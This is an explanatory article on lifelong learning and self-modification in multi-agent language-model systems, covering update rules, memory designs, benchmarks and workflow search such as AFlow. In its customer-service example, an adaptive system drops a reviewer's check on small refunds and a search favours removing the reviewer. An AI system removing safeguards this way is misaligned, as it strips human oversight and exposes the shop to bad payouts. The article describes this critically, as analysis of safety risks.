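# Lifelong learning and self-modification in multi-agent AI systems, and their safety

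## What changes when a group of AI agents keeps learning after deployment?

A large language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is a language model that uses tools and memory to complete a task in steps. For example, it might read a request, search a database, read the result and then issue a payment. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide the work, exchange messages or share a memory. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual reasons for using more than one agent: each can specialise, several can work at once, and others can take over when one fails.

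Most multi-agent systems are fixed pipelines. Before deploying the system to real users, people choose the roles, write each agent's instructions (its prompt), pick the tools and set the order of work. An adaptive system, often called "self-evolving" in the literature, keeps changing some of those parts after deployment in response to what happened in earlier tasks. Engineers can also change a fixed pipeline by releasing a new version, but an adaptive system makes the changes itself, often without a person reviewing them first.

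An AI system can be autonomous without being adaptive, though the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes systems that follow code paths written in advance from agents that choose their own steps and tools. Such an agent can choose every step within a task and still begin the next task exactly as it began the last one.

### A customer-service team

A shop might use three agents for customer service. A router sorts incoming messages into general questions, technical problems and refund requests. A refund agent looks up the order, applies the shop's policy and proposes an amount. A reviewer checks the proposal and either releases the payment or passes the case to a human clerk. These parts are ordinary. Anthropic uses the sorting of refund requests as an example of routing, and OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists a refund agent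 as one that other agents can call as a tool.

Suppose a customer returns a pair of headphones with a list price of $80. The customer bought them in a bundle with a $70 speaker and paid $120 for both, a 20 percent discount. The refund agent proposes $80, the reviewer rejects the proposal, and the clerk settles on $64. In the fixed pipeline, the agent makes the same mistake on the next bundle request and the clerk has to correct it again, until an engineer notices and edits the prompt.

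An adaptive version could save a note about bundles for the refund agent to find next time. It could write a small program that calculates the discounted share and add it to its tools. After a few dozen such cases, it could create a bundle specialist and have the router send those requests directly to it. It could also drop the reviewer's check on refunds below $20 because the reviewer had approved every one for a month. That last change saves money but removes a safeguard. Misevolution, which is self-modification with harmful results that nobody intended and no attacker caused, can start this way.

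### The update loop

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write all of these changes as one rule. In simplified notation, the parts of the system that can change are

θ = (model, memory, tools, workflow)

| Part | Contents | A possible change in the customer-service team |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model behind each agent, including its weights, the numbers that training sets | More training on refunds that the clerk approved |
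| Memory | Prompts and stored records of earlier cases | A note on how to refund one item from a bundle |
| Tools | Programs that the agents can call | A calculator for bundle discounts |
| Workflow | The roles, and the steps through which a task passes | A bundle specialist; no review below $20 |

Write τ for the record of one task attempt and r for the feedback on it. An update procedure f then produces the next version of the system:

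θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

In the bundle case, τ runs from the customer's message to the rejected proposal, and r consists of the rejection and the clerk's $64. The procedure f can range from asking a language model to write down one lesson to a training run, but either way it has only τ and r to work from. For example, if the team wrongly refuses a customer who then leaves without complaining, r may look like a success.

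An agent gets less feedback in deployment than in the laboratory, where it can attempt the same task many times. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) explains that real tasks arrive in the order of the user's work, and that the user may move on after a single response, so the agent can't make another live attempt.

Over a sequence of tasks T₀, T₁, …, Tₙ the rule repeats, so that θⱼ₊₁ = f(θⱼ, τⱼ, rⱼ). Gao and colleagues define the best f as the one that makes the total score

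U(θ₀, T₀) + U(θ₁, T₁) + … + U(θₙ, Tₙ)

as large as possible, where U measures how well a version of the system does on a task. Every version's score enters the sum, so a bad change costs something on each task it touches until a later change undoes it. The sum has no separate term for safety. Safety affects the choice of f only as far as U happens to measure it, unless designers add a check that can block an update.

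More can change in a group than in a single agent. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes each generation of the system by its agents, its environment, the rules for messages, who passes work to whom, and the agents' shared strategies. The next generation depends on all of these and on the history of attempts and criticism. A change can happen within one agent or in the arrangement between agents. It can also replace the whole design, with a search procedure choosing among competing designs.

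In a group, it is also harder to tell which agent caused a change in performance. If the reviewer's approval rate climbs from 80 to 95 percent in a month, the refund agent may have improved, or the reviewer may have started to approve bad proposals. The approval rate alone is not enough to tell which happened. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) argues that what each agent learns, and how the knowledge spreads, depends on the connections between agents, which makes improvement across tasks harder to attribute and evaluate. The paper bases this claim on reasoning, since its experiments covered only single agents.

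### Changes that outlast the task

Agents adjusted their behaviour within a task well before they carried anything over to the next one, as *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes. In early methods, an agent criticised its own failed attempt and tried again, but generally kept nothing afterwards. Later methods stored memories and libraries of skills (reusable procedures) without changing the underlying model. More recent systems also automatically check and revise what they store.

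Under the strict definition in *SEA-Eval* (2026), an agent that resets after every task is not evolving, however sophisticated its reasoning within the task. Gao and colleagues also require a lasting effect on behaviour that comes from the agent's own experience, though their survey includes early and partial forms. Much of the work on multi-agent "evolution" does not meet the strict definition. Qi and colleagues tabulate twelve methods that change a group's structure, membership or shared memory. Six build an arrangement for the task at hand and then discard it, two make lasting changes offline, and only four make lasting changes while the system is in use.

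An agent can keep records without learning from them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for an agent to be "always on": it keeps its identity across restarts, maintains durable records that it can alter, and uses those records in later actions. A refund agent that remembers an open ticket overnight meets all three without having learned anything. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that write software, sets a stricter standard, requiring an agent to retain an update, reuse it and benefit from reusing it. In the tests of *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), saving an update did not necessarily lead to effective reuse, and better knowledge did not guarantee better capability, so a growing memory file is poor evidence that a system is improving.

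Ding and colleagues point out that designers can't assess an agent's safety one task at a time once a past record can shape, or even license, its next action. Checking for a clean prompt and authorised tool calls is enough for an agent that resets after each task, but not for one that keeps its records. For example, the shop's bundle note, written in March, can still steer a refund in September after the policy has changed. A filter on September's messages would miss the problem because the fault is in the memory.

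### Older roots

Machine-learning researchers have long studied the same difficulty under the name of lifelong or continual learning, in which a model must improve over a long sequence of tasks while keeping what it learned earlier. The classic obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, where training on a new task overwrites the weights that held an old one. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on sums involving the number one, then on sums involving two, and the network lost the first set. A common remedy is to mix old examples into the new training. Software engineers approached self-change differently. In the early 2000s IBM promoted "autonomic computing", in which a program monitors itself, analyses what it finds, plans a change and carries it out, much as f does. The engineers of such self-adaptive software generally specified in advance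 what could change and towards what target, whereas a language model can propose a change that nobody listed. Ding and colleagues also point to the cognitive architectures Soar and ACT-R, which kept facts apart from procedures and governed each by its own rules. They argue that today's agents have inherited the vocabulary of these architectures but don't enforce the rules.

Agents can suffer catastrophic forgetting even when their weights stay frozen and only their prompts, memories and code change. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* In one experiment, an agent practised first on 50 requests that lacked some detail, where it needed to ask the user, and then on 50 complete requests, where needless questions lowered its score. One of the three methods they tested, GEPA, rewrites a shared section of the prompt after reviewing past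 attempts. It raised accuracy on the incomplete requests by 15.5 percentage points during the first block, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained by the end of the second, because later edits had compressed or overwritten the earlier rules.

### The case for adaptive systems

Fang and colleagues present adaptive multi-agent systems as the last of four stages. In the first, model offline pretraining, developers train a model on a fixed body of text and do not update it after deployment.

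In the second, model online adaptation, they keep adjusting the weights after deployment, mainly by two techniques. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good replies to refund requests, so that the model becomes more likely to produce similar ones. Reinforcement learning can work without example answers. The model makes attempts, a scoring rule rates each one, and training shifts the weights towards behaviour that scored well. When the scores are based on people's judgements of which answers are better, the technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

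In the third stage, multi-agent orchestration, several agents exchange messages while their weights stay unchanged. The fixed customer-service team is an example. In the fourth, multi-agent self-evolving, a population of agents keeps refining its prompts, memory, tool use and pattern of interaction in response to feedback. Fang and colleagues describe each stage as building on the one before. That may be accurate as history, but the order is not a technical requirement. A team of agents can rewrite its own memory even if nobody has ever fine-tuned its models after deployment.

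They also propose three laws for such systems, modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics:

1. Endure: the system must stay safe and stable during any modification.
2. Excel: subject to the first law, it must preserve or improve its performance on existing tasks.
3. Evolve: subject to the first two, it must be able to improve its own parts as tasks, environments or resources change.

The laws are ranked by priority, so if dropping the reviewer's check let bad refunds through, the first law would forbid the change however much faster it made the work. But the laws are goals for designers, and nothing in the update rule enforces them.

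The second law is also ambiguous. Qi and colleagues require only that the expected score, averaged over a range of tasks, not fall from one generation to the next. A customer-service team that got better at technical problems and worse at refunds could satisfy that. On a stricter reading, performance must not fall on any kind of task, and the prompt edits that erased most of GEPA's earlier gain would violate the law.

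*Towards AGI* (Kar, Zonunpuia and Ralte, 2026) suggests how a designer might build in such conditions. In its system, one language model routes tasks to a smaller working agent. If the agent fails, a second model writes it a new tool. If it keeps failing, a third model trains a clone of the agent, which takes over only if it beats the original by a set margin on validation tasks. The paper's formal problem statement also sets a ceiling on the probability of an unsafe run. The ceiling stands in for the first law and the margin for the second, though such a ceiling is only as reliable as the method for estimating the probability.

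Surveys from 2026 respond to the call for systems that carry experience from task to task. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, expect agents to keep a persistent workspace of files, logs and applications and to build reusable skills in it. Qi and colleagues want a closed loop in which a group diagnoses its own failures and reorganises itself in response. Ding and colleagues accept that persistence is useful but emphasise rules for what may persist, what may act and what people can revoke. None of these surveys describes a finished technology. Fang and colleagues called full self-evolution a long-term goal in 2025, and Gao and colleagues likewise treat evolution without human intervention as an aspiration.

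The first reason for the proposal is that redesigning agents by hand takes time and labour and scales badly. Fang and colleagues argue this using the example of a customer-service agent that meets new products, revised policies and unfamiliar requests. The argument is plausible, but they do not measure how long engineers take, or how much an adaptive system would save after someone has checked its changes. A shop that revises its refund policy twice a year may find it easy to edit a prompt by hand.

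Qi and colleagues add that the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the size of the team. Three agents have six possible one-way links between them, and so 64 possible communication maps, while six agents have 30 links and more than a billion maps. Neither people nor an automated search can try them all, so the number of maps makes design hard but doesn't show that a machine will do it better.

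Any system that resets loses its lessons by definition. This doesn't show whether keeping them helps, which has to be measured.

There is some evidence that the surroundings of a deployed system keep shifting. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had agents in use or in pilot, and analysed survey responses on 86 such systems, between April and November 2025. Some teams reported that a newer model could break an agent's workflow, because the prompts and tests had been developed around the old model's behaviour. One team had to run old models alongside the new. So fixed designs do become outdated, and the cause can be the release of a better model. But model upgrades also count against some forms of adaptation. Teams said they avoided fine-tuning and reinforcement learning partly because they would have to pay for the training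 again with each upgrade.

These teams chose fixed designs deliberately. Sixteen of the 20 used predefined workflows. In the survey, people wrote the prompts in 79 percent of systems, often with a language model's help, and only 9 percent used an automatic prompt optimiser. In 68 percent, the agents took ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in. The sample is small, leans towards the researchers' own contacts, and predates the systems of 2026, so the percentages may have changed. The teams' reasons are likely to last longer. They said they gave up some capability for more control because control kept the agents reliable. Engineers like these would need persuading before they replaced a fixed refund team with an adaptive one.

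## How does a team of agents learn from past tasks?

Notes like the shop's one about bundles let agents learn while their models stay the same. After a task, a program saves a note about what happened. Before the next task, it searches the saved notes and copies the closest matches into the agent's prompt. This avoids the cost of training, and people can read the notes to see what the system has learned. How much the agents gain depends on what the program saves, how it chooses which notes to copy, and, in a team, which agents can read which notes.

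### Notes for a single agent

Researchers first developed these methods for agents working alone. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested an agent on website tasks such as finding a product in a shop. Whenever a language model judged an attempt successful, the agent turned it into a reusable routine, called a "workflow", with placeholders for details such as the product's name. Later routines could build on earlier ones. For example, the agent extended a routine for finding a place on a map to look up the place's postcode. The agent solved 35.5 percent of the 812 web tasks in the WebArena benchmark. The best earlier autonomous system had solved 23.5 percent, and a version of that system with the same view of the web pages as the new agent solved 15.0 percent.

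This method learns only from successes. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also learns from failures. After each attempt, its agent writes up to three short strategies, and after a failed attempt these include warnings about what to avoid. On 684 WebArena tasks, ReasoningBank raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5 to 48.8 percent, while Agent Workflow Memory reached 44.1 percent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ReasoningBank's gain was smaller, from 41.7 to 46.3 percent, and Agent Workflow Memory did slightly worse than the agent without memory. On the shopping tasks, adding failed attempts raised ReasoningBank's success rate by 3.2 points but lowered that of Agent Workflow Memory, which does not treat them as failures, by 2.2 points.

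Both methods need feedback on whether an attempt succeeded, but nobody may provide it in deployment. The language model that judged ReasoningBank's shopping attempts was right 72.7 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of varying accuracy and found similar results between 70 and 90 percent, so ReasoningBank tolerates a fair amount of error in these judgments.

### Three kinds of memory

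A team can also learn which of its members is good at what. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents LLMA-Mem, a memory system for teams that keeps three kinds of record.

Episodic memory holds one entry for each past task. The entry lists the task, the team, the actions, the outcome and one to three lessons that a language model draws from them. The customer-service team's entry for the headphones case would include the rejected $80, the final $64 and a lesson about bundles.

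Procedural memory holds general strategies that the system has distilled from several episodes, such as a rule for refunding any item from a bundle. Each procedure carries a count of its successes s and failures f, and LLMA-Mem estimates its reliability as

s / (s + f)

Transactive memory records each agent's success rate and its skill at different types of task, along with which combinations of agents have suited particular tasks. The shop's system might record that the refund agent handles single items well but often gets bundles wrong, and use this when it divides the work.

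Wu and colleagues show one procedure that an agent learned during coding tasks. The first agent creates a working file before anyone plans or discusses, and the others build on that file. The procedure had 24 successes and 22 failures, a reliability of 0.52. That number is hard to interpret on its own because LLMA-Mem adds a success whenever the team uses a procedure and the task goes well, whether or not the procedure was the reason. If the team would have succeeded on half of those tasks anyway, the procedure made almost no difference.

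### Retrieving a memory

When a new task arrives, LLMA-Mem searches the procedures first and turns to episodes only if no procedure is relevant enough. It ranks each candidate by

score = relevance + importance

To measure relevance, a separate model turns the task and the stored text into lists of numbers, and the system calculates their cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction and is 1 for a perfect match. A procedure's importance is its reliability, and an episode's importance is the score the team earned on that task. LLMA-Mem standardises relevance and importance, which usually means subtracting the candidates' average and dividing by their standard deviation, so that neither dominates merely because it varies more. The agent receives the top three items.

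Suppose a customer wants to return one of three shirts from a "three for two" offer, and the refund agent has four procedures in its memory. The numbers are invented.

| Procedure | Similarity | Successes | Standardised similarity | Standardised reliability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order before proposing an amount | 0.70 | 38 of 40 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Refund the discounted share of a bundle | 0.82 | 12 of 20 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
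| Confirm the address before sending a replacement | 0.62 | 9 of 12 | −1.1 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| Split a voucher across the items in an order | 0.66 | 5 of 10 | −0.5 | −1.2 | −1.7 |

The agent gets the first three items. The bundle rule is the one it needs, but a general habit ranks above it because it has a better record. The third item is unrelated to the request. It takes the last of the three places because it has a better record than the voucher rule, which matches the request more closely.

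### Turning episodes into procedures

Every N tasks, LLMA-Mem consolidates its episodes into procedures:

1. It groups episodes that have similar lessons.
2. It skips any group with fewer than two successful episodes.
3. For each remaining group, a language model writes one general strategy from the successful episodes.
4. It removes a procedure if another one rests on all the same episodes and more.

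In the coding and research tasks, an episode counts as a success if it scores at least 60 out of 100.

The choice of N affected scores when Wu and colleagues tried four values on coding tasks with the model Qwen3-32B. Consolidating every five tasks gave an average score of 49.43, against 45.07 for every two tasks, 46.87 for every ten and 47.30 for every 20. They suggest that a short interval produces procedures from too little evidence, while a long one leaves useful lessons confined to single episodes. The same model scored 48.01 with no memory, which was higher than its score with LLMA-Mem at three of the four intervals.

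### How much did the memory help?

The main experiment used MultiAgentBench, a set of tasks for teams of agents. Wu and colleagues ran 100 tasks in each of three environments (coding, research and databases) with each of four models. Agents had private memories, and N was five.

The benchmark gives each task a score for the quality of the result and another for how well the agents planned and communicated. Write Sₜ for the average of the two on task t. The researchers first compute the running average up to each task,

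A(t) = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₜ) / t

and then average all the running averages over the 100 tasks. The table shows how far LLMA-Mem changed this final figure, compared with the same team without memory.

| Model | Coding | Research | Databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.60 | +0.83 | +1.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +1.20 | +5.92 | +0.65 |
| Qwen3-next-80B | +0.27 | −0.59 | +2.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.42 | +1.44 | +3.19 |

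Wu and colleagues found an improvement in every combination of model and environment except one. Their introduction claims an improvement in all of them, but they acknowledge the exception when they discuss the results. Most of the gains are small, and the table gives no margins of error, so a gain of 0.27 points could easily be chance. The gain of 1.42 points for Qwen3-32B on coding may also overstate the benefit, because it comes from the best of the settings they tried on those same tasks.

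Averaging twice also gives early tasks more weight, because the first task enters all 100 running averages and the last task only one. The first ten tasks carry about a third of the total weight and the last ten less than 1 percent, although the memory is almost empty at the start and fullest at the end. This weighting explains the one negative result, for Qwen3-next-80B on research tasks. Memory raised the model's task score by 10.67 points and lowered its communication score by 1.90. Wu and colleagues blame the weaker communication for the negative result, but the plain average of the two scores rose by 4.4 points. If every task counts equally, memory helped in nine of the 12 combinations rather than 11, and the average gain is about 1.4 points rather than 1.5. The overall benefit is therefore similar, but the results for particular models are less certain than they appear in the table.

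Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the outcomes for all four models, including its own. If it favoured its own work, this would distort comparisons between models more than comparisons of one model with and without memory. The scores could still overstate the benefit of memory if memory made the team's output look better without improving it.

Wu and colleagues also tested two other memory systems, MARBLE and A-Mem, on the same tasks. They compared each system with the team without memory 12 times, and the team scored lower with memory in 13 of the 24 comparisons. The largest drop was 5.5 points, in DeepSeek's coding score with A-Mem. So adding memory to a team is not safe by default. LLMA-Mem had the highest score in eight of the 12 combinations, and it used fewer tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and that users pay for) than either of the other systems. The researchers report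 a saving of 19.4 to 171.7 percent. Since a saving can't exceed 100 percent, these figures probably show how much more the other systems used.

### Private or common memory?

The memory topology determines which agents can read and write which records. In a local topology, each agent has its own store and learns from the others only through their messages. In a shared topology, all agents use one store. A hybrid topology keeps episodes private but shares procedures and team statistics. Wu and colleagues compared the three on the coding tasks, using Qwen3-32B and consolidating memory every five tasks.

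| Topology | Private to each agent | Common to the team | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | All three kinds of memory | Nothing | 49.43 |
| Shared | Nothing | All three kinds of memory | 48.62 |
| No memory | | | 48.01 |
| Hybrid | Episodes and the agent's own view of the team | Procedures and team statistics | 46.92 |

The researchers attribute the advantage of local memory to the agents' different roles. One agent may write code while another looks for faults, and a lesson from one job can be useless or harmful in the other. With local memory, an agent retrieves only what it learned in its own role. In the shop, "approve quickly when the order matches" might be good advice for the refund agent but bad for the reviewer.

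The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, though it is plausible. If lessons from other roles were the only problem, the hybrid topology should have scored between local and shared memory, because it shares less than the shared topology does. Instead, it scored lowest, below using no memory. The test also covers only one model in one environment, and local memory beat shared memory by only 0.81 points.

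Other work partly supports this explanation. *LatentMem* (2026) argues that raw records from a common store overload agents and miss what each role needs, so it converts them into a compact form for each role. In *MemCollab* (2026), agents that reused memory from a different language model could do worse than agents using their own, so the problem can arise even without different roles. The paper then compared attempts by different models and kept only the guidance that held for both, and this shared memory beat private memory. *MemCo* (2026) argues that the value of another agent's experience depends on the environment and the decision at hand, so it combines a local store with a shared one. In *EpiCon* (2026), a common bank of lessons improved results for two kinds of agent team and several models. Sharing can evidently work when a system filters or reorganises what it shares.

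With private memory, new information that every agent needs must be given to each one separately, a drawback that a coding benchmark may not reveal. If the shop changes its refund policy, for example, each agent's memory has to be updated. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) predicts that future search agents will check facts together and update a shared view of what is true. A designer could reasonably have agents share facts but keep their working habits private, though Wu and colleagues did not test this division.

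### Does a larger team learn more?

Wu and colleagues also tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents. Only 16 of the research tasks could support seven agents, so the test is small.

| Model | Task score, one agent | Three | Five | Seven | Tokens, seven agents against one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 78.2 | 6.4 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.1 | 72.4 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 6.7 times |
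| Qwen3-next-80B | 61.0 | 58.0 | 63.3 | 75.7 | 6.2 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.3 | 72.9 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 5.0 times |

Seven Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents used about 6.4 times as many tokens as one agent and scored 1.1 points higher. Qwen3-next-80B gained almost 15 points, mostly when the team grew from five agents to seven, and Qwen3-32B did best with three agents. The test had 16 tasks, so a few lucky results could produce or hide such differences.

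The researchers conclude that a smaller team can beat a larger one when its memory supports learning better. But every team in this test used LLMA-Mem. Without a comparison to teams of the same sizes that had no memory, the results can't show whether memory made the smaller teams competitive or whether the larger ones were harder to coordinate, as studies of fixed teams have found.

### Reuse across environments

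All of these tests keep an agent in one kind of environment or let it learn each kind separately. A long-lived agent may have to move between a web browser, a database and a customer-service system, each with its own set of actions. In *LifeMem*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a memory for a single agent that moves between environments like these. They tested it in ten environments, with 12,489 tasks to learn from and 1,230 to test on.

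LifeMem sorts past attempts by the steps they share, even if the topics and wording differ. A language model compares each new attempt with similar ones and either adds it to an existing group or starts a new group. To keep the groups specific, the system represents each attempt as an arrow of length 1, x₁ to xₙ, and calculates the length of the average arrow:

R = |(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n|

If all the attempts are alike, the arrows point the same way and R is close to 1. The more the attempts differ, the more the arrows cancel out and the lower R is. LifeMem splits any group with more than 50 attempts and an R below 0.95. A language model then writes one skill for each group. When a new task arrives, the agent receives similar attempts from the same environment and the skills written for their groups. Those skills may draw on attempts from other environments.

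With GPT-4o mini, LifeMem raised the average score from 28.8 without memory to 44.1, while the best of three rival memory systems reached 41.9. Qiu and colleagues also measured forgetting by comparing the agent's score on each task just after learning it with its score at the end of the whole sequence. With LifeMem, scores rose by 3 to 7 percent on average, depending on the model. With AutoSkill, which distils skills from one unsorted pool, they fell by 6 to 9 percent. In some cases, LifeMem did worse than no memory. In web browsing, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 48.1 without memory and 34.1 with LifeMem.

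The order of tasks also affected the score. The 44.1 came from a sequence that grouped similar tasks together, and shuffling the tasks lowered it to 39.6. Holding shuffled tasks until five of the same type had collected raised it to 41.6. Customers don't sort their requests by type, so the shuffled score is probably the better guide to a real deployment.

Most of LifeMem's benefit on familiar tasks came from the past attempts themselves. GPT-4o mini scored 42.8 with attempts alone, 37.6 with skills alone and 44.1 with both. Skills were more valuable on unfamiliar tasks. After the agent learned from a retail customer-service environment, its success rate on airline requests rose from 32 to 38 percent, and skills alone were enough to produce the full increase.

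### Memories that mislead

An agent that finds a similar case in its memory tends to copy what it did then. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found this in three agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. Copying helps when the old answer was right, but otherwise the agent repeats the error and stores it again, which makes further repeats more likely. One agent, which answered questions about health records, got 16.9 percent right with a fixed memory of 100 examples. Its accuracy fell to 13.0 percent when it stored every attempt and rose to 38.9 percent when it stored only correct ones. But the researchers identified the correct attempts by comparing them with known answers, which a deployed system usually lacks. When a language model chose which attempts to store, the health agent still improved to 31.4 percent, but a driving agent did worse than with its fixed memory.

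Even correct memories can lower performance if they are irrelevant to the task. ReasoningBank solved 49.7 percent of shopping tasks when it retrieved only the most similar experience, 46.0 percent when it retrieved two, and 44.4 percent when it retrieved four. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the extra memories added noise or contradicted each other. LLMA-Mem has a fixed target of three retrieved items, and its paper does not test other numbers.

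LLMA-Mem would be slow to detect that a once-correct memory has become outdated, because s / (s + f) gives an old success the same weight as a recent failure. After a policy change, a refund procedure with 38 successes in 40 uses would have to fail 11 times in a row before its reliability fell below 0.75, and the system would have to recognise all 11 as failures. Wu and colleagues list staleness among the things they did not measure. Even detecting the change may not be enough. *STALE* (2026) tested assistants on 400 scenarios in which new information implicitly invalidates an old memory. Models that recognised a memory as outdated did not reliably act on the update, and they were easily misled by questions that assumed the old information was still true.

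Lessons can also conflict when a model consolidates them and drops the conditions under which they hold. For example, "refund the discounted share" may be correct for bundles and "refund the list price" for single items, but without those conditions the two lessons contradict each other. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, observed such overgeneral lessons, as well as lessons that merged unrelated tasks and lessons that fitted only the exact cases seen before.

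In their clearest experiment, GPT-5.4 started with 19 puzzles that it could already solve without memory. It updated its notes after each puzzle, with access to the correct solutions. After ten rounds through the set, it solved little more than half of the puzzles. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the decline. In a further test, four newer models managed their own notes freely over 400 steps. All four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 fell from a peak of 80 percent to 68 percent, below the 78 percent it scored without notes.

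Deleting a bad rule may not remove its influence. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop in which a faulty rule shapes an attempt, the system stores the attempt, and a language model later derives the same faulty rule from it. They compared four designs across three benchmarks and three models. Agents that stored only rules succeeded on 49.0 percent of new tasks, agents that stored both rules and raw attempts on 49.3 percent, and agents that stored only raw attempts on 53.5 percent. The best design, at 59.9 percent, stored raw attempts, wrote fresh guidance for a task when that seemed useful, and discarded the guidance afterwards. An agent with no memory averaged about 41 percent, so stored rules helped, but less than the raw attempts they were derived from.

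These results count against LLMA-Mem's use of stored rules. But LLMA-Mem also keeps the original episodes and waits several tasks before consolidating, both of which Zhang and colleagues recommend. They also accept that raw records aren't enough on their own, because the records keep accumulating and a model can read only a limited amount at once.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran into that limit with a small Qwen model in *Self-Consolidation for Self-Evolving Agents*. Four memory methods failed with 32 past attempts because the prompt became too long. The researchers' method trains a short block of numbers to stand in for many attempts and places it in the prompt. This let the model use 32 attempts, and it solved 76.2 percent of database tasks, hardly more than the 76.0 percent that Agent Workflow Memory had reached with 16. The method also makes oversight harder, because a clerk can read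 and correct a note about bundles but not a block of numbers.

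## How can a system redesign its own roles and workflow?

A note about bundles gives the refund agent new information, but the next request still passes from the router to the refund agent to the reviewer. To change that path, a program needs a description of the workflow that it can edit and rerun. Researchers mostly write this description as a graph or as code.

In a graph, each node is an action, such as a call to a language model or a database lookup, and each edge shows where the information goes next. The customer-service team has a node for each agent and one for the clerk, and an edge carries the proposed amount from the refund agent to the reviewer. A program can redesign the team by adding or deleting nodes and edges. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reusable template from the graph that a system uses for one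 task. Some methods improve the template for all later tasks, while others build a graph only for the current task.

Conditions and loops are awkward to express in simple graphs but easy to express in code. For example, a few lines of code can send refunds above $20 to the reviewer and try again if the reviewer objects. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) uses code for this reason.

### How AFlow searches

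AFlow treats redesign as a search for the workflow that scores highest on a given set of tasks under a given scoring function. It can change the prompts and the code that links one model call to the next. The researchers kept the model and its settings fixed to make the search manageable. They also supplied ready-made building blocks, such as one that reviews and revises an answer and one that combines several answers.

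AFlow uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games. The search builds a tree of options and explores the promising branches most often, but it occasionally tries the others. Each point in AFlow's tree is a complete workflow instead of a board position, and each branch is an edit to a workflow.

1. **Start.** The program runs a one-step workflow, a single model call without a special prompt, five times on a sample of tasks with known answers. It keeps the tasks whose scores vary most between runs.
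2. **Select.** It picks an earlier workflow to edit, usually one with a high score.
3. **Edit.** A language model receives that workflow, a list of earlier edits to it and their effects, and a log of its answers beside the correct ones. The model then makes one change.
4. **Run.** The program runs the new workflow five times on the chosen tasks and averages the scores.
5. **Record.** It saves the score and notes whether the edit helped, so that the model can avoid repeating a bad one.

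Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the best scores stop improving or the search reaches its limit, which was 20 rounds in the experiments. One weakness is that the program may drop tasks in the first step if the one-step workflow fails them every time, because their results don't vary. A better workflow might help most on such tasks.

In step 2, the program chooses among the best workflows so far and the original one. With n candidates, the probability of choosing candidate i is

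P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

where sᵢ is its score and s_max is the highest score. The researchers set λ to 0.2 and α to 0.4. The first term therefore divides 20 percent of the probability equally, and the second divides the other 80 percent in favour of high scores.

### Redesigning the refund team

Suppose the shop has 50 old refund requests and knows the amount the clerk approved for each. After four rounds, the search might have produced these workflows. The scores are invented, and the last column applies the formula to them as percentages.

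| Workflow | Edit | Made from | Correct refunds | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None: one agent proposes an amount | | 62% | 5% |
| B | Add a reviewer that returns doubtful proposals | A | 74% | 10% |
| C | Tell the refund agent to share a bundle discount between the items | B | 80% | 62% |
| D | Let the reviewer change the amount itself | C | 77% | 22% |

The next edit will probably start from C. Because the record shows that D made things worse, the model might add a bundle specialist instead. Workflow A keeps a small chance of being selected, so the search can restart from it if the later versions bring no improvement.

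Edit D resembles a mistake from a real search. On school mathematics problems, AFlow added a step that reviewed and changed answers without working them out again, and accuracy fell. In a later round, it rephrased the problems but overemphasized the word "discount", which also lowered accuracy.

The score measures performance only on the 50 test cases. If none of them is fraudulent, a reviewer that sometimes blocks a correct refund can only lower the score, and the search will favour workflows without a reviewer. The shop would have to add fraudulent cases to the test or forbid edits that remove the reviewer.

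In October 2024, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues reported an average score of 80.3 on six benchmarks with GPT-4o mini, compared with 72.8 for a single call to the model and 76.0 for the best hand-designed method. Their lead over that method was 4.3 points, which they report as a relative gain of 5.7 percent. The lead was 9.8 points on one set of short programming problems but only 0.7 on the school mathematics problems, where a single call already solved 92.7 percent. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4o mini, so these figures are a poor guide to what the same search would add today.

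### Writing whole agents

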